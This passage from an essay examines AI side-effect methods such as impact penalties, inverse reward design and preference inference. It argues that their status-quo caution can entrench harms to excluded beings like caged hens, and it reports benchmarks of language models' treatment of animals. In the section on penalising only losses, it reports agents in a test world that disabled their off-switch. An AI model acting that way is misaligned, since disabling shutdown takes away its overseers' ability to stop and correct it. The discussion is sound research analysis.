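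If Cohen is right, many impact penalties protect the wrong thing. A robot could replace David with a perfect copy and incur no penalty if its state description didn't record which statue was the original, even though the original, which Cohen wanted to save, would be gone. Bader also notes that Cohen's view sometimes requires people to actively preserve a thing, not just avoid destroying it. But a penalty with an inaction baseline gives a robot no reason to stop damp from ruining a painting.

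### What waiting is worth

Caution can also make sense for someone who has no special regard for existing things and is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argue that uncertainty about environmental costs should lower the estimated net benefit of activities whose damage is irreversible. People may learn more later, but they can't act on what they learn if the decision can't be undone. Economists call the value of keeping the ability to act on later information quasi-option value.

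Suppose draining a wetland is worth 6, while keeping it is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Keeping it is worth 5 on average, so owners who had to make a permanent decision today would drain it. But suppose a survey next year will show whether keeping it is worth 0 or 10, and the delay would lower the value of draining it to 5. After the survey, the owners would drain the wetland and get 5 if keeping it is worth 0, and would keep it if it is worth 10. Waiting is therefore worth 7.5 on average, compared with 6 for draining it now.

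According to the OECD, this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. In the example, all the benefit of waiting comes from the survey. Without it, the owners would know no more next year than they do now, and their best option would be worth 5 on average.

A machine that has no feature for the wetland's frogs won't learn about them by waiting. Leaving the wetland alone is useful only if people are studying it in the meantime and can change the machine's instructions. Option value therefore supports the asymmetry assumption only while somebody is learning about the wetland.

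Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose mosquitoes from the wetland spread malaria to a nearby village. Deaths during the survey year can't be undone, whatever the survey finds. If they raise the cost of delay from 1 to 5, above the break-even cost of 4, waiting is worth (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, and draining the wetland immediately is better. An owner who leaves the villagers out of the calculation still puts the cost at 1 and commissions the survey.

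The OECD points out that investments can be irreversible too, as when a fishing fleet buys boats that have no other use, so a policy that protects nature may commit people to costs they can't recover. The option that looks like waiting doesn't always keep the most choices open, so someone has to compare what each option closes off, and for whom.

### Testing for bias

People may also accept these arguments too readily because they like what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord describe a study that asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% chose their own service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

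Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is a mistake, and they propose a reversal test for detecting such mistakes. Suppose someone thinks raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. The test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they believe intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small step either way makes things worse. Most values of a continuous quantity are not local optima, so Bostrom and Ord think such a person needs to explain why the current level should be one.

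Bostrom and Ord accept that there is sometimes a good reason to keep things as they are. The argument that evolution has already found a good design may work for hearts. Transition costs may be another reason. The United States could lose more than it gained by switching to metric units, and making everyone four inches taller would mean redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Risk is a good reason if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, but uncertainty alone is not, because unexpected results can also be good. And someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway may see no reason to create better-off people in their place, or to change a person so much that she becomes somebody else. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these reasons is strong enough to justify opposing safe improvements in intelligence.

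Their double reversal test is meant to take all these reasons into account. Suppose a chemical accidentally gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to offset it. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and with the therapy's effect remaining, everyone will become cleverer than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would then add poison to the water to keep intelligence where it was. If the higher level is worth keeping then, there is a strong case for using the therapy even without the accident. Bostrom and Ord allow that the two situations may differ morally in other ways, such as the difference between acting and allowing.

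Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modifying, that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof. Nebel offers a partial defence of people who fail the test. On Cohen's view, a change in either direction might damage an existing way of life that has value. That is a reason to oppose both changes, though their benefits may outweigh it. Nebel gives an example in which there is no such value to protect. A genie offers to move Britain's traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with new signs and new memories for every driver, at no cost. Many people would say that the current practice of driving on the left gives Britain no reason to refuse.

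### A machine that prefers small changes

The vase examples behind much of the research on side effects pass the reversal test. An intact vase can't become more intact, so it can only change for the worse. Other things a machine affects, such as the temperature of a room or the oxygen in a river, can go up or down, and a penalty that counts every deviation discourages both. A designer who uses such a penalty needs to explain why neither direction is likely to be an improvement.

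Diminishing returns only weakly explain why small changes would be harmful. In the √x example, suppose a person at 4 is equally likely to move up or down by the same amount. The average value falls by 0.00016 if the amount is 0.1, by 0.016 if it is 1, and by 0.59 if it is 4. Increasing the amount tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, makes the loss about a hundred times as large. A penalty proportional to the amount rises only tenfold, so it is either too high for small changes or too low for large ones. Bostrom and Ord say that their test is also less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. Both arguments suggest that a designer should worry much more about large changes than small ones, at least when a change is as likely to help as to harm.

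The designer has a better answer, however, if the machine's changes are more likely to do harm than good. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender, the machine lowers content diversity because doing so frees attention for revenue. The designer needs to claim only that this machine would tend to move diversity the wrong way, not that diversity is now at its best level. Bostrom and Ord would accept this version of the argument from risk, since the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

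This answer justifies restraining the machine, but not preserving the status quo. It gives people who understand diversity no reason to leave it alone, and it gives the machine no reason to refuse when they ask it for a particular improvement. It also doesn't apply where the omitted thing is already at its minimum, because the machine can't reduce it further.

The double reversal test bears on the choice of baseline. Bostrom and Ord distinguish the status quo as the present level of something from the status quo as whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The first corresponds to the starting-state baseline and the second to the inaction baseline. Suppose a river's oxygen level is 6, a drought is about to lower it to 4, and a robot could install a solar-powered aerator that permanently adds 2. Most people would want the aerator during the drought to keep the level at 6. When the drought is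 ending and the level is about to rise to 8, few would want the robot to remove it. The test then gives a strong case for installing the aerator even without a drought.

A penalty that counts gains as well as losses leads a robot to a different conclusion. With the starting-state baseline, the robot has a reason to install the aerator in the drought and then remove it, to keep the level at 6. With the inaction baseline, it has a reason not to install the aerator in the drought, and to remove one it has already installed. With the stepwise baseline, which compares only the latest action with doing nothing, the robot would leave an installed aerator running, but the penalty discourages it from installing one. Without a drought, the improvement from 6 to 8 counts as an impact under all three baselines, so the robot will make it only if the task reward outweighs the penalty.

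## What happens when the status quo harms beings the learner leaves out?

A robot that declines to aerate a river passes up an improvement. Caution can cost more than that where present arrangements already hurt beings whom the machine leaves out. Farms in the European Union had room for 401.1 million laying hens in 2025, according to the European Commission (2026). Of those places, 143.1 million (35.7%) were in enriched cages, which are wire cages with a perch and a nest box. (The Commission counts maximum capacity and had only older data for some countries.)

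Suppose an AI system takes over a farm with such cages. Its reward is the value of the eggs minus the costs. The system has a feature for the number of caged hens because it has to feed them, but the designer gave that feature no weight in the reward. Assume that life in a cage is bad for a hen. Since only a weight is missing, this should be an easy case for methods meant to handle incomplete rewards.

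### Three methods on one egg farm

Suppose first that the machine uses inverse reward design, and that the designer tested her reward only on farms with cages. If those farms had no other housing, every plan available to the machine kept the same number of hens in cages. That number then cancels out of the calculation, and the machine stays as unsure about caging as it was at the start. If one of the farms also had a barn, and her reward still led the machine to fill the cages, the machine infers that she probably doesn't mind caging. Rob made the same inference about the vase in his training room.

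Staying unsure doesn't help the hens either if the machine is risk-averse. Suppose the owners could replace the cages with an aviary, a shed where hens move freely between several levels, costing 1 unit more per hen. None of the training farms had an aviary, so the weight on its unfamiliar features, such as loose litter and birds in flight, might be −10, 0 or +10. The machine scores each plan relative to its training farms, the reference point that worked best for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Because those farms had cages too, keeping the cages scores 0 under every candidate reward, however much that candidate penalises caging. The aviary scores −11 in the worst case, so the machine keeps the cages.

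The machine would keep the cages even if it were certain that caging harms the hens. If every candidate reward included a loss of 3 per hen for caging, the worst case for the aviary would still be −1 + 3 − 10 = −8.

With Shah and colleagues' method, the machine infers the owners' preferences from the presence of cages. Suppose cages save the owners 1 unit per hen compared with a barn. The owners either ignore the hens' suffering or count it as a loss of 3, and they choose each kind of housing with probability proportional to exp(value).

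| Owners' attitude | Value of cages | Value of barn | Probability of choosing cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suffering | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Count it as 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | 0.12 |

Seeing cages therefore favours indifference by about 6 to 1. A machine that started at even odds becomes 86% confident that the owners don't care. If the owners have chosen cages three times, replacing them as they wore out, the odds rise to about 230 to 1.

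The machine is probably right that these owners are indifferent to the hens' suffering. But it is wrong to treat their indifference as a measure of how much that suffering matters, because the harm then counts as evidence that the harm is acceptable.

The result is hardly better when the evidence is weak. If cages saved 10 units per hen, owners of both kinds would choose them more than 99.9% of the time, so the learner could infer almost nothing about the owners' attitude from the cages. But the algorithm's prior pulls any weight without evidence towards zero, so the hens would still count for little or nothing.

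Shah and colleagues expect a room to reveal preferences that a robot's designer forgot to state, because people easily forget preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. Nobody thinks to mention the vase because it has always been intact, and the robot can see that it is. But a designer may forget hens because nobody around her acts as if they count. A machine that studies her surroundings then finds the same omission there.

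An impact penalty does not depend on a theory about the owners. The cages are shut in all three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues tested, so leaving them shut incurs no penalty. Suppose scrapping a row of cages would rule out half the states the machine could otherwise reach. Relative reachability scores that as a deviation of 0.5, so with a penalty weight of β = 5, the penalty is 2.5 for freeing the hens and 0 for keeping them caged.

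If a machine running an egg farm does nothing, the feed and ventilation stop and the hens die. A sensible designer would therefore define the baseline as the farm's normal operation. This protects the hens from starvation, but it also makes their caging and slaughter part of the default, since egg farms kill each flock when its laying declines and put young hens in the same cages. If the machine's description of the world doesn't distinguish individual hens, the new flock restores the old state exactly, and the penalty for killing the previous flock is zero.

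### A forest the machine might clear

The same caution can protect beings whom a machine leaves out. Suppose a second machine manages a crop farm beside a forest. Its reward doesn't count wild animals, and clearing the forest would increase the harvest. If the training farms had no forest, a machine that uses inverse reward design avoids the trees as Rob avoided lava. An impact penalty also discourages clearing, because a forest takes many decades to grow back. Neither machine has a feature for badgers or owls, but both protect them because the animals live among trees, which the machines can measure. The tracking assumption therefore holds in this case.

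Inferring preferences from the state of the world gives less reliable protection. If villagers have needed timber and farmland for two centuries but have left a nearby forest standing, the machine should infer that they value it. That inference also protects the forest's animals, even though the villagers may care only about shade and Sunday walks. A remote forest would be standing whether or not anyone valued it, so the machine has no evidence either way and clears it, just as RLSP walked over the far-away vase. This method therefore gives the least protection to animals that live far from people.

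Even in the village forest, preserving the status quo protects only against harms that disturb the trees. It wouldn't stop the machine from poisoning the voles that gnaw the seedlings, because the forest would look much the same afterward.

Leaving a forest alone is also not obviously good for the wild animals in it. Clearing it would kill many of those now living there and take food and shelter from the rest, which is a strong reason to think that leaving it alone protects them. But many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of these die early from hunger, cold or predators. Clearing the forest would mean that fewer animals are born. Someone who thinks such short lives contain more suffering than pleasure might not regret that, but someone who values the animals' freedom or the survival of their species would regret it a great deal.

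### What the sign depends on

Let h₀ be how well the excluded beings fare now, and h₁ how well they would fare on average after a large change of the kind that caution prevents. Each time caution prevents such a change, it benefits them by

h₀ − h₁

The result is positive if the change would have left them worse off and negative if it would have left them better off. This leaves out changes in the number of beings, which would matter in the forest. The numbers in the table are invented.

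| Case | h₀ | h₁ | Effect of preventing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals doing well in a forest, which the machine would clear | 2 | −5 | +7 |
| Caged hens, which the machine would move to an aviary | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Caged hens, to which the machine would add more hens per cage | −3 | −5 | +2 |

Present suffering is therefore not enough to make caution harmful. An egg-maximising machine without a penalty is unlikely to build aviaries and more likely to crowd the cages, just as the recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cut content diversity. A cautious machine may be better for the hens than that one.

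The comparison changes when the proposals come from people who care about hens. Suppose some of the large changes under consideration are aviaries and the rest are more crowded cages. If one in ten is an aviary, the average h₁ is −4.6, and caution benefits the hens by 1.6 for each change it prevents. If half are aviaries, the average is −3 and caution makes no difference. If more than half are, caution harms the hens. A blanket penalty can therefore protect the hens at first and later harm them as public opinion shifts, without any change in the machine. It can never help beings already at the lowest possible level, like the person at 0 in the earlier gamble.

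### Harms that nobody has noticed

Many people already recognise the harm to the hens, and a designer could add a weight for them. But the goodness assumption covers everything a designer leaves out, including harms that no one has recognised. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that there is probably at least one very large harm of this kind at any given time. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. His benchmark is roughly a million victims a year, or something morally comparable.

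Williams's inductive argument starts from history. Nearly every society has had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people who did harm sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, and his generation did not have such parents.

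The disjunctive argument doesn't rely on history. A society can go wrong about who matters, what harms them, how severely to punish, what it owes the poor or what it owes future people, and in each case it can err in more than one direction. Suppose someone is 95% confident about each of 15 independent claims, such as that the incarceration rate is not a catastrophe. The probability that all 15 are true is

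0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

She should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one is false, even though she is confident of each.

Williams considers these figures conservative, because the full list would be longer and some of the possible mistakes exclude one another. For instance, a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance of at least one would be 75% instead of 54%. But the argument is weaker if fewer of the questions on the list are separate. The claims that it is acceptable to farm pigs, hens and fish may all be true or all be false, depending on whether animals matter much. If all 15 claims were linked in this way, the chance of a mistake would be only 5%.

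Williams answers several objections. Moral relativists can say that there is no objective standard for a whole society to violate. He rejects that view but accepts that it would defeat the argument, and he addresses the paper to people who believe in moral facts. Others may excuse anyone who couldn't have known better. He replies that a sincere Nazi might deserve less punishment but would still have led a morally terrible life. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but he thinks it naive to assume that ours has. A sceptic could add that every generation judges its ancestors by its own values, and would find fault with them even if values drifted without improving. This objection weakens the inductive argument but not the disjunctive one.

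Farmed animals are among his examples. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, then the slaughter of about 100 million pigs a year in the United States is comparable to killing a million people, which meets his benchmark. By similar arithmetic, the EU's caged hens would meet it if caging a hen for a year were about 1/143 as serious as gravely wronging a person.

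If Williams is right, the goodness assumption is probably false for somebody. It doesn't follow that a machine should start changing things, because, as he points out, people who can't identify what they are doing wrong would be making random changes, which are as likely to make matters worse as better. He also considers the opposite policy, in which a society tries to minimise its effect on the world by doing only what survival requires and avoiding anything with long-term consequences. This is close to the bet behind impact penalties. Williams agrees that it might reduce the risk of committing something like murder or slavery, but such a society would never help anyone it had a duty to help, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents.

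Guarding against each possible mistake separately doesn't work well either. Someone unsure whether animals matter can become a vegan, but a country unsure whether it fights too many foreign wars or too few has no safe choice. Precautions also compete for money, and nobody can guard against a mistake that no one has thought of.

Williams therefore recommends faster moral and scientific progress and a society that can change course quickly, since these would help with any catastrophe. As an example of what to avoid, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked further amendments on the subject. Practical arrangements can be just as hard to reverse. Williams notes that giving up meat would mean retraining half a million workers in American meat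 processing and replanting land now used for animal feed.

An impact penalty discourages the machine from closing off states that are available now, but it does nothing to keep present arrangements easy to leave. If the owners have signed a 20-year loan for new cages, the loan is part of the baseline.

### How language models treat animals

The egg-farm machine represents its hens with one number. An AI system built on a language model has learned from a lot of text about hens, including arguments for and against cages. But it is still uncertain how much weight the system gives hens when its task doesn't mention them.

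*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested this with a farming game in which nine language models each drove two tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the game stopped and the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, swerve around it, which usually used 2 units, or take a long detour. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything. Each model played 30 shifts under each of two sets of instructions. Neither set mentioned animals, but one told the model that its score depended partly on behaving as a moral agent, without defining what that meant.

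The table shows how often the models drove over an animal that blocked their way. It omits Claude Sonnet 5, which had a rate of 17.8% with the morality criterion but no comparable result without it.

| Model | With the morality criterion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
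| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Hitting a rock used 10 units of fuel, and all nine models steered around nearly every rock, so they understood the choice. They could also see the animal's name. With the morality criterion, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would spend the fuel. Without it, the model called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". The animals were therefore an unweighted feature, and a general request to behave morally was enough to make most of the models give them weight.

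Four points in the instructions about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, were enough to reduce that weight. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. Gemini's rate also stayed low when they were replaced with an equally long passage on topics such as the weather, so the length of the instructions was not the cause. A real farm system would have pages of operating instructions. When the researchers told two of the models that their score depended on how they treated animals, both killed fewer than 1%, but a designer has to think of animals before giving that instruction.

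All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, although the models never gave this as a reason. Some of the wild species, such as mice and opossums, may also count as pests. The prompt specified which animal was in the way, so the game can't show whether a model would notice an animal that nobody pointed out.

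*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents, booking outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. On average, 65% of the available outings involved no animal exploitation, and no model chose these more often than an agent picking at random would. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, and the two weakest models chose a harmless outing only 19% of the time. Random picking is a harsh standard because the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the best match for each request. A model could score badly just by being attentive to the customer. But when the models worked for a company that described itself as caring about people, animals and places, their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

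The differences between outings reveal more than the averages. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and a camel ride in Morocco 2%. They tended to do better where the activity's welfare problems had received more attention in web searches, news articles and Wikipedia, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. The researchers couldn't examine the training data, and 13 scenarios is a small sample. Still, we would expect this pattern if models learn which harms matter from how much people already object to them. The egg-farm machine makes a similar inference when it treats undisturbed cages as a sign that cages are acceptable.

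Models show a related pattern when they state their views. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that expressed speciesism, which means treating beings worse because of their species. A typical statement praised a jacket made of pig leather. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the statements about fur as wrong but 28% of those about meat, which broadly matches Western custom. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat won't regard these low figures as a failure. But the results suggest that a lack of information doesn't explain the figures, because the models often classified a statement as speciesist without classifying it as wrong.

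Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked four models, all now old, to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied with 59.4% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. In the tractor game, by contrast, farmed animals did better than wild ones. The models may be treating animals according to their usual role in human life, which would explain both results, since a pig is food in a sentence about eating and property in a farmer's field.

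Models' attitudes can differ from people's, however. On a seven-point scale of speciesist attitudes, seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while American adults averaged about 3.6. When a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities both needed the only dose of a medicine, people favoured the human, while the models showed no preference. Jotautaitė and colleagues take such results as a sign that further training could reduce the bias, but warn that widely used models could entrench current attitudes by reproducing them.

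### Leaving reform to people

Someone who favours cautious machines can accept all of this and reply that people should decide how to treat animals. The egg-farm machine gives hens no weight, so it can't tell a good aviary from a bad one. If it opened the cages in a shed that wasn't ready, frightened birds might crush one another. If it let the hens into the fields, foxes would kill many of them. A machine with firm views about hens would carry a different risk, because those views might be wrong and it could apply them to thousands of farms at once.

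People are also reforming egg farming already. In 2021, 44.9% of the EU's hens were in enriched cages, according to Compassion in Food Business' *Egg production in the EU*, which comes from a campaign group and cites the Commission. The Commission's figure for 2025 is more than nine percentage points lower. In late 2025 the Commission held a public consultation on the welfare of farmed animals. Agence Europe's *Broad public support for end of cages in EU* reports about 190,000 contributions, with a large majority in favour of phasing out cages for several species. (People who answer consultations are not a random sample of the public.)

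But reform can be slow. EIALP, an animal-law organisation that wants cages abolished, complains that the Commission has been reluctant to follow through on its commitment. If the share of caged hens kept falling at the average pace since 2021, the last cages would be gone by about 2040. Postponing that whole decline by one year would add about 143 million hen-years in cages.

A machine could cause such a delay just by running the cages more efficiently, even if it never resisted reform. Suppose the cages then save 2 units per hen instead of 1. In the earlier calculation, the probability of choosing cages rises from 12% to 27% for owners who count the hens' suffering as 3, and from 73% to 88% for indifferent owners. If eggs also become cheaper, people may buy more of them, and farms will keep more hens.

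Most penalties would not count this growth. Suppose the owners spend their profits on a new shed with cages and put a copy of the machine in charge of it. The copy's baseline includes the cages because they were there when it started work. Only a comparison with a world where nobody built the machine would count the additional hens as an effect, and even that would leave out the hens who were already in cages. The new shed could also mislead the next learner. If a machine stocked it by default, its cages are weak evidence of what the owners want, but a learner that doesn't account for this will treat them as another 6-to-1 sign that the owners don't care.

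The defence also assumes that the machine merely allows the harm, but this machine orders the hens, shuts the doors and sends the flock to slaughter. A person who did these things couldn't say that she had left the matter to others. A machine would merely allow the harm if it monitored a neighbour's farm and did nothing about the cages. Using the farm's normal operation as the baseline hides this difference, because the baseline then includes the machine's own routine.

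So the defence gives a good reason to stop the machine from redesigning the farm on its own initiative, but no reason to let it run more cages, or run them more cheaply, without penalty. Leaving reform to people also requires the machine to help when they attempt it. If the owners ask for an aviary, the machine still incurs a penalty of 2.5 for scrapping a row of cages, so unless they offer a large enough reward for the conversion, it scores higher by leaving the hens in their cages.

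## Can the hedge be repaired?

One obvious way to make the egg-farm machine help with an aviary is to let the owners' permission cancel the penalty. Other remedies change which effects the penalty counts, add other beings' interests to the reward, or restrict caution to certain acts and periods.

### Asking before acting

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of an agent's world into free, locked and unknown. The agent may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones, such as the condition of a priceless vase. Features the user hasn't mentioned are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

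Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the method first discards questions whose answers couldn't change what the robot does. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another part of a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box. The robot doesn't ask about another door and another box in the building, because its best route would never disturb them, whatever the user permitted.

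If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses the question that minimizes how much it could lose by not asking a different one. Suppose the only route it knows the user accepts is 20 steps long. Crossing the carpet would take 8 steps and going through the door would take 16, but the robot doesn't know whether the user allows either. If it asks about the door, it could miss a saving of 12 steps, because the user might have allowed it to cross the carpet. It asks about the carpet instead, since it can then miss a saving of at most 4.

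Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 random layouts, each with ten carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. It beat a simpler greedy rule most clearly when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. A badly chosen question makes the robot slower but not less safe, because the robot still leaves alone everything the user hasn't said it may change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, covers robots that start with no acceptable plan. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds such a plan or proves that none exists.

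On the egg farm, this method lets the machine scrap the cages without a penalty once the owners permit it. But the machine asks only about changes that would help with its task. Opening the cages wouldn't produce more eggs, so it never asks about that, and it needs no permission to keep the hens caged because that changes nothing. It would ask whether it may put more hens in each cage. If the owners agree, the hens lose the protection that its caution had given them.

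### Asking about values

*Active Inverse Reward Design* proposes asking the user about the reward instead of individual features. In its example, Alice dislikes overnight flights but forgets to tell her flight-buying assistant, because it never wrongly chose one during testing. The assistant shows her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't have chosen either flight herself, but her preference for the daytime one shows that she minds flying at night. Ordinary inverse reward design (IRD) misses this because it learns only from the reward that Alice thinks is best.

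In tests with simulated designers, small sets of options did better than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, even when the researchers picked the options at random. But the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* tries to fix this by continuing to ask questions about the reward as the agent meets new environments. In small grid worlds, it identified the true reward after 10 to 30 questions. The earlier single-environment method came close after about 50 but never identified it completely. When each batch of environments contained new features, the newer method needed about 40 questions.

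However, those new features were already on the agent's list, with a value of zero until the experimenter switched them on. So the experiment shows that an agent can learn the weight of a feature it encounters late, but not that it can detect a feature missing from its list. The answers also came from a program with access to the true reward, whereas a real designer may not know what she thinks about something new.

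People also leave things unsaid because they consider them inevitable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. The metro would take her to the museum, but she would miss the river and the centre.

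Tulli and colleagues' robot considers what the tourist might believe about the city and works out which places every route would then have to pass through. It asks her about these places and stops once it knows either that it can include all those she might want or that it can't include all those she does want. In simulated 8×8 grids, this reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2 in three of the four environments. The method has not yet been tested with real users.

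Repairs in which the machine asks people before acting depend on people being able to recognise what they want when asked, even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand. That ability is a good reason to ask. A farmer who has never thought about the badgers in a wood may well think about them when a machine asks to clear it.

But questions only help with values that people have forgotten, not with beings they don't care about. Indifferent owners asked to choose between cages and a barn will usually choose cages, and the machine would take each answer as further evidence that they don't care. The machine could ask an animal-welfare inspector instead, but somebody would have to decide that the inspector's answer counts for more than the owners'.

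### Penalising only losses

Another repair is to penalize only losses, so that improvements no longer count as damage. Suppose a machine measures its impact using two auxiliary goals, and it could score 10 on each before a reform. Afterwards it could score 6 on one and 14 on the other. The average absolute change is 4, but the average loss is only 2, because the gain counts as zero. If the reform is worth 3 and the penalty weight is 1, the machine rejects the reform when the penalty counts all changes (3 − 4 = −1) and carries it out when the penalty counts only losses (3 − 2 = +1).

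If the reform raised both scores to 14, the absolute penalty would still be 4, but the loss-only penalty would be zero. If the scores instead became 2 and 18, the loss-only penalty would also be 4, enough to block the reform. Counting only losses therefore removes the penalty on improvements that close off nothing, but a large reform usually closes off something.

Penalizing only losses also lets the machine gain power without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in the off-switch world, where a shutdown ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal. If, for example, the agent could score 0 on its auxiliary goals after doing nothing and being shut down, but 10 after disabling the switch, then disabling it would change the score by 10 without causing any loss. With an inaction baseline, the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch,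 while the versions that also counted gains left it alone.

The pattern appeared in one small world, and the researchers report that it didn't hold in another test, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also acknowledge that penalising gains can make it harder for an agent to achieve desirable changes. A designer who uses the same penalty for both purposes therefore has to choose between protecting the off-switch and making reform easier.

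Penalizing only losses may make things worse for the caged hens. Relative reachability, as used in the egg-farm example, already counts only losses, and it still gives the machine a penalty of 2.5 for scrapping a row of cages. If the machine could order another shed full of cages, doing so would add options without removing any, so a loss-only penalty would be zero. A penalty on all changes would at least discourage the new shed.

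A better penalty would discourage the machine from increasing its own power while leaving it free to improve the lives of others. To tell these apart, the machine has to measure its own power separately from how well others fare.

### Counting more parties

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other parties' prospects to the agent's reward. When the agent finishes its task, it receives

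α₁ × its own reward for the last step + γα₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives how well some other party can expect to do from that state, and P(V) is the probability of that function. As before, γ is the discount per step. The numbers α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

In one experiment, two agents work at the same time, and each has to make a box in a factory with only one key. The first agent receives its own reward plus a share of the second agent's reward at every step. The table shows how the outcome depends on that share.

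| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't make its box. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, but this saves the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 makes returning it worthwhile. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first. A penalty based only on the first agent's abilities could miss this harm, as with the locked bedroom.

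The same approach could help the hens if someone gave them a value function. Suppose a hen's life has the values used earlier (−3 in a cage, −1 in an aviary, −5 in a more crowded cage) and an aviary costs 1 unit more per hen. If α is the weight on hens, replacing the cages changes the machine's score by 2α − 1 per hen. The machine builds the aviary if α is above 0.5, and avoids crowding the cages if crowding would save less than 2α per hen.

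Alamdari and colleagues also propose a loss-only version of the formula, which ignores any improvement on the starting state. Their example is a toy that several agents want to play with. An agent using the ordinary formula moves the toy closer to most of the others, but one using the loss-only version leaves it where it is, because moving it would put it further from one of them. On the egg farm, the loss-only version would discourage crowding but give the machine no reason to build an aviary, however high α was. Including the hens in the formula is therefore not enough if it gives no credit for improving their present condition.

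### Who counts, and how much?

The formula needs a value function for each party, and the 2021 paper does not try to explain how to obtain or represent realistic ones. It suggests observing the environment, running simulations or asking many people. Observation would reveal little about what caged hens want.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) offers a shortcut in which the agent estimates another agent's rewards by considering what it would receive in the other's position. This works only if the two share at least some rewards. A machine rewarded for eggs and low costs would wrongly conclude that a hen values them too.

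Even if the value functions are accurate, somebody has to put them on a common scale. If one engineer records a hen's life in a cage as −3 and another records it as −0.3, the same α gives the hen a tenth of the weight in the second engineer's machine. With α at 0.6, the first machine would build the aviary and the second wouldn't. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that this is a classic philosophical problem and that the right coefficients may be hard to find.

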